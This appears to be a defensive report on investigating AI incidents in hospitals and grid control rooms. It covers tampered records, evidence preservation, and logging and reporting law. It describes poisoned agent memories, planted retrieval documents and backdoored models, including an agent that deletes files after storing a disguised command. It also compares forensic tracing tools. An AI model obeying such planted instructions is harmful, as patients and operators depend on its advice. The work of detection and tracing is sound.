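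The records also don't show that the overdose caused the bleeding. In the earlier example, 2% of such patients bleed seriously on the correct dose and 4% on the doubled dose, so about half of the bleeds on the doubled dose would have happened anyway.

To judge intent, the investigator can compare all the results from that period with the laboratory's copies. If the record system halved every creatinine result that morning, a software fault is the more likely explanation, though someone may have caused the fault. If 12 patients' results each moved just past a dosing threshold and all the others are correct, an accident is hard to believe. The comparison has to include patients who came to no harm, because a search limited to patients who bled would mostly find dangerous changes, whether or not they were deliberate.

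Suppose the audit trail shows that someone entered the change from a technologist's account. Door records might place the technologist in another building at the time, and the workstation's log might show a remote connection. If the hospital didn't keep those records, the investigator can identify the account but not the person who used it. The missing records are a record-keeping failure and don't count as evidence against the technologist. Zhao recommends reporting the question of who made the change as undecidable and naming the record that would have settled it.

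### The same questions in a control room

In the earlier grid example, three meters appeared to show 130 megawatts (MW) on a line that can safely carry 120, so an agent recommended cutting cheap generation. The historian, the control centre's database of past telemetry, will also show 130 MW. That record proves what the software received but not how much power was flowing.

A fourth, independent meter recorded 100 MW. If the three ordinary meters also stored 100 MW internally, the values changed on the way to the control centre. If they stored 130 MW, the investigator should check their calibration and scaling. Power flows change constantly, so the readings must all come from the same moment.

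Rerunning the dispatch calculation with 100 MW removes the overload and the reason for the cut. One run is enough for this step because conventional software normally gives the same answer each time, but checking the agent's recommendation still takes repeated runs.

Many data historians save space by storing a new value only when it differs enough from the last one. This discards the small fluctuations that could have shown that forged measurements contained too little noise. A utility that wants to use such evidence has to keep some telemetry uncompressed.

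### Tracing bad advice to a memory

The altered creatinine was easy to find because the investigator already suspected it. An agent with persistent memory may have used dozens of notes, and the false one may look ordinary. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example of an agent that deletes a user's files after storing a delete command that an attacker had disguised as a maintenance rule. The audit works backwards from the deletion to the retrieved memory, and then to the outside text it came from.

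Such a trace shows the path a memory took, but the most suspicious memory on that path may not have caused the agent's error. In an example from *DriftGuard* (2026), a payment agent has one memory that looks malicious but has no effect, while a normal-looking one supplies the false payment address. Removing one memory at a time and re-running the agent can identify the cause, but testing ten memories with 20 runs each takes 200 runs. The method can also fail if two memories contain the same false statement, because removing either one leaves the other in place.

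Investigators who look only at the agent's behaviour may blame the model. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested cases from finance and health records in which documents that looked like official policies were planted in a store shared by three agents. An existing log-analysis method was given 64 of the harmful results and attributed all of them to the model. The method looks for the step where a run went wrong, which may be why it never identified the stored document. An organisation that followed this diagnosis would retrain the model and leave the false document in the store.

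Ahad and colleagues also developed a test that checks how the output would change if the stored data were different. It identified the responsible entry in 87.5% of cases with no false alarms. The same team designed the attacks used to evaluate the test, so an unfamiliar attack might be harder to trace.

Goh and colleagues warn of the opposite mistake, in which hospitals take the effects of a poisoned model for an attack on the data it reads. Investigators can get a first indication by giving the same context to a different model that they trust. If the second model also gives the bad advice, the context is probably the cause. If it doesn't, the original model may have a backdoor or may just be worse at the task.

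### Tracing bad answers to retrieved documents

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which introduced a tool called RAGForensics in 2025, describes itself as the first work on tracing poisoned texts in a retrieval store. It starts from a user's report of a wrong answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, developed a newer tool, RAGOrigin, which needs only the question, the wrong answer and the document store:

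1. It ranks the stored passages by similarity to the question and divides them into small groups.
2. It has a model answer the question from each group in turn, and stops when enough groups no longer produce the wrong answer.
3. It scores the passages examined so far on their similarity to the question, their relevance in meaning and how strongly they lead a model to the wrong answer.
4. It splits the passages into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, and labels the high-scoring group as poisoned.

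The researchers tried nine attacks on collections of millions of texts. Five attacks planted a specific wrong answer, and four made the system refuse to answer. These are the results for two of the collections:

| | RAGForensics | RAGOrigin |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned texts missed, wrong-answer attacks | 0–1% | 0% |
| Poisoned texts missed, refusal attacks | 54–87% | 0% |
| Sound texts wrongly flagged | 0–6% | 0–3% |
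| Refusal attacks that still worked after removal of the flagged texts | 56–93% | 0% |

Both tools were good at tracing attacks that planted wrong answers, which would usually be more dangerous in a hospital than refusals. However, RAGForensics found none of the planted policy documents in the tests by Ahad and colleagues, so its success depends heavily on how the attacker words the text.

RAGOrigin took about two seconds per case, but it is reliable only if users report errors honestly and poisoning caused the error. Its last step always produces a high-scoring group, so if the model had made an ordinary mistake, or a malicious user had reported a correct answer as wrong, the tool could flag sound documents and staff might delete them. Someone who knows the subject should therefore read the flagged passages before anyone removes them. Despite the paper's title, the tool identifies texts,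 not who wrote them. An investigator needs the store's upload log to find out who added a document.

### Tracing errors to training data

*Poison Forensics* (Shan et al., 2022) describes a method for tracing one wrong output by an image or malware classifier back to poisoned training data. The method divides the training data into groups, tests whether the error depends on each group, and discards the groups it doesn't depend on until mostly poisoned examples remain. The paper reports that over 98.4% of the examples the method flagged were poisoned, and that the method found over 96.8% of the poisoned examples.

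Those rates don't carry over to other kinds of system. When Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to retrieved documents, it wrongly flagged 11% to 55% of the clean ones. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) points out two further obstacles for models that complete computer code. Their developers don't record how each training example changed the parameters, and there are no retrieved documents to examine.

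A hospital or utility that bought its model has to leave this tracing to the vendor. The buyer can hand over the failing case and ask for an investigation, preferably under a contract that already requires one. The source is even harder to find if several hospitals trained the model through federated learning because, as Abtahi and colleagues warn, this method obscures which participant supplied the poison.

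### Containing the damage without destroying the evidence

Staff should retest the man's blood on a separate analyser and correct his dose before anyone examines the logs. They can then switch the agent off, or stop it from acting by itself, while the ward continues with its usual procedures. CISA recommends that plans for safety and cyber incidents include steps for bypassing or replacing a failed AI system.

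Restoring a backup immediately might fix the record but overwrite the evidence. The team should first copy the database, the logs, the agent's memory and its saved context, calculate a hash of each copy, and write down who handles it. Evidence can also be lost when interface software deletes old messages on a schedule or a vendor replaces the model version that gave the advice, so the team has to stop the deletions and contact the vendor early.

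Recovery then depends on what the attacker changed:

- **Records.** Staff should correct the false value but keep it visible as an error, so that later readers can see what the doctor saw. They also have to recalculate anything derived from it and review other decisions that relied on it.
- **Memories.** Yang and colleagues, who built the *MemoryDojo* tests, compare the memory before and after a session to find the entries which that session added or changed. A cleanup also has to find any copies in notes that the agent wrote later.
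- **Retrieved documents.** Staff should remove the false document from the store, along with any copies and summaries, and then repeat the questions that produced wrong answers.
- **Models.** The training-data manifest shows which versions learned from the false data, and so which earlier version the developer can return to while retraining.

When nobody knows which memory is false, *MemAudit* (2026) ranks an agent's memories by their estimated effect on the harmful result and by how oddly they fit with the others. Removing the suspicious ones substantially reduced the success of attacks, including MINJA, in which one user misleads others through a shared memory. Because removal does not guarantee a full repair, the agent should still pass repeated tests before it returns to work.

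Restoring the whole memory from an old backup is simpler but loses every reliable note added since that backup. It also requires a backup from before the attack. If a hospital keeps backups for 30 days and discovers a planted note after 90 days, every backup it has contains the note.

### What the law requires in Europe and the United States

Much of this evidence will exist only if organisations choose to keep it. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, but *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that the article doesn't require cryptographic protection such as a hash chain. Zhao adds that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular question.

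The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets the new dates at 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, and the later one covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

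Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they were on the market earlier, which may matter for public hospitals. The Act's entry for electricity covers safety components, so an agent that only summarises outage requests would probably not count as high-risk.

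Other rules already apply to hospitals and utilities whether or not they use AI. In the EU, these include the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In the United States, they include the health privacy law HIPAA and NERC's security standards for the high-voltage grid. A 2022 law, CIRCIA, adds a reporting duty for critical infrastructure that depends on a final rule from CISA. The main duties are:

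| Rule | Logging or reporting duty | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, logs | Providers and users keep the logs of high-risk systems | At least 6 months |
| AI Act, incidents | Providers report serious incidents with high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| NIS2 | Energy companies and health-care providers report significant incidents | Warning within 24 hours, notification within 72 hours, final report a month later |
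| GDPR | Organisations report breaches of personal data to the authorities | 72 hours after learning of the breach |
| HIPAA | Hospitals record activity in systems with patient data, and tell patients about breaches | Notice within 60 days of discovery |
| NERC standards | Grid operators log security events on important control systems and report attacks that compromise them | Logs for 90 days; report within 1 hour of identifying a reportable incident |
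| CIRCIA | Covered organisations report substantial cyber incidents | 72 hours, once the final rule applies |

The AI Act's reporting duty will probably have little practical effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply. For medical devices, the EU's existing device rules govern most incident reports instead.

The laws also define a breach differently. The GDPR expressly includes the unlawful alteration of personal data, so a changed creatinine result can count even if nobody copied the record. HIPAA's definition covers impermissible access, use and disclosure. An outside intruder who changed the result would normally have accessed the record too, but it is less clear whether the definition covers a change made by an employee whose job includes editing the record.

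All these reporting deadlines start only when an organisation learns of an incident or identifies it as reportable. If a hospital mistakes the effects of tampering for ordinary illness, no deadline starts, but the retention period for its logs keeps running. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that some poisoning attacks go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months. By then, an organisation that kept its logs only for the legal minimum of 90 days or six months could have deleted the decisive entries.
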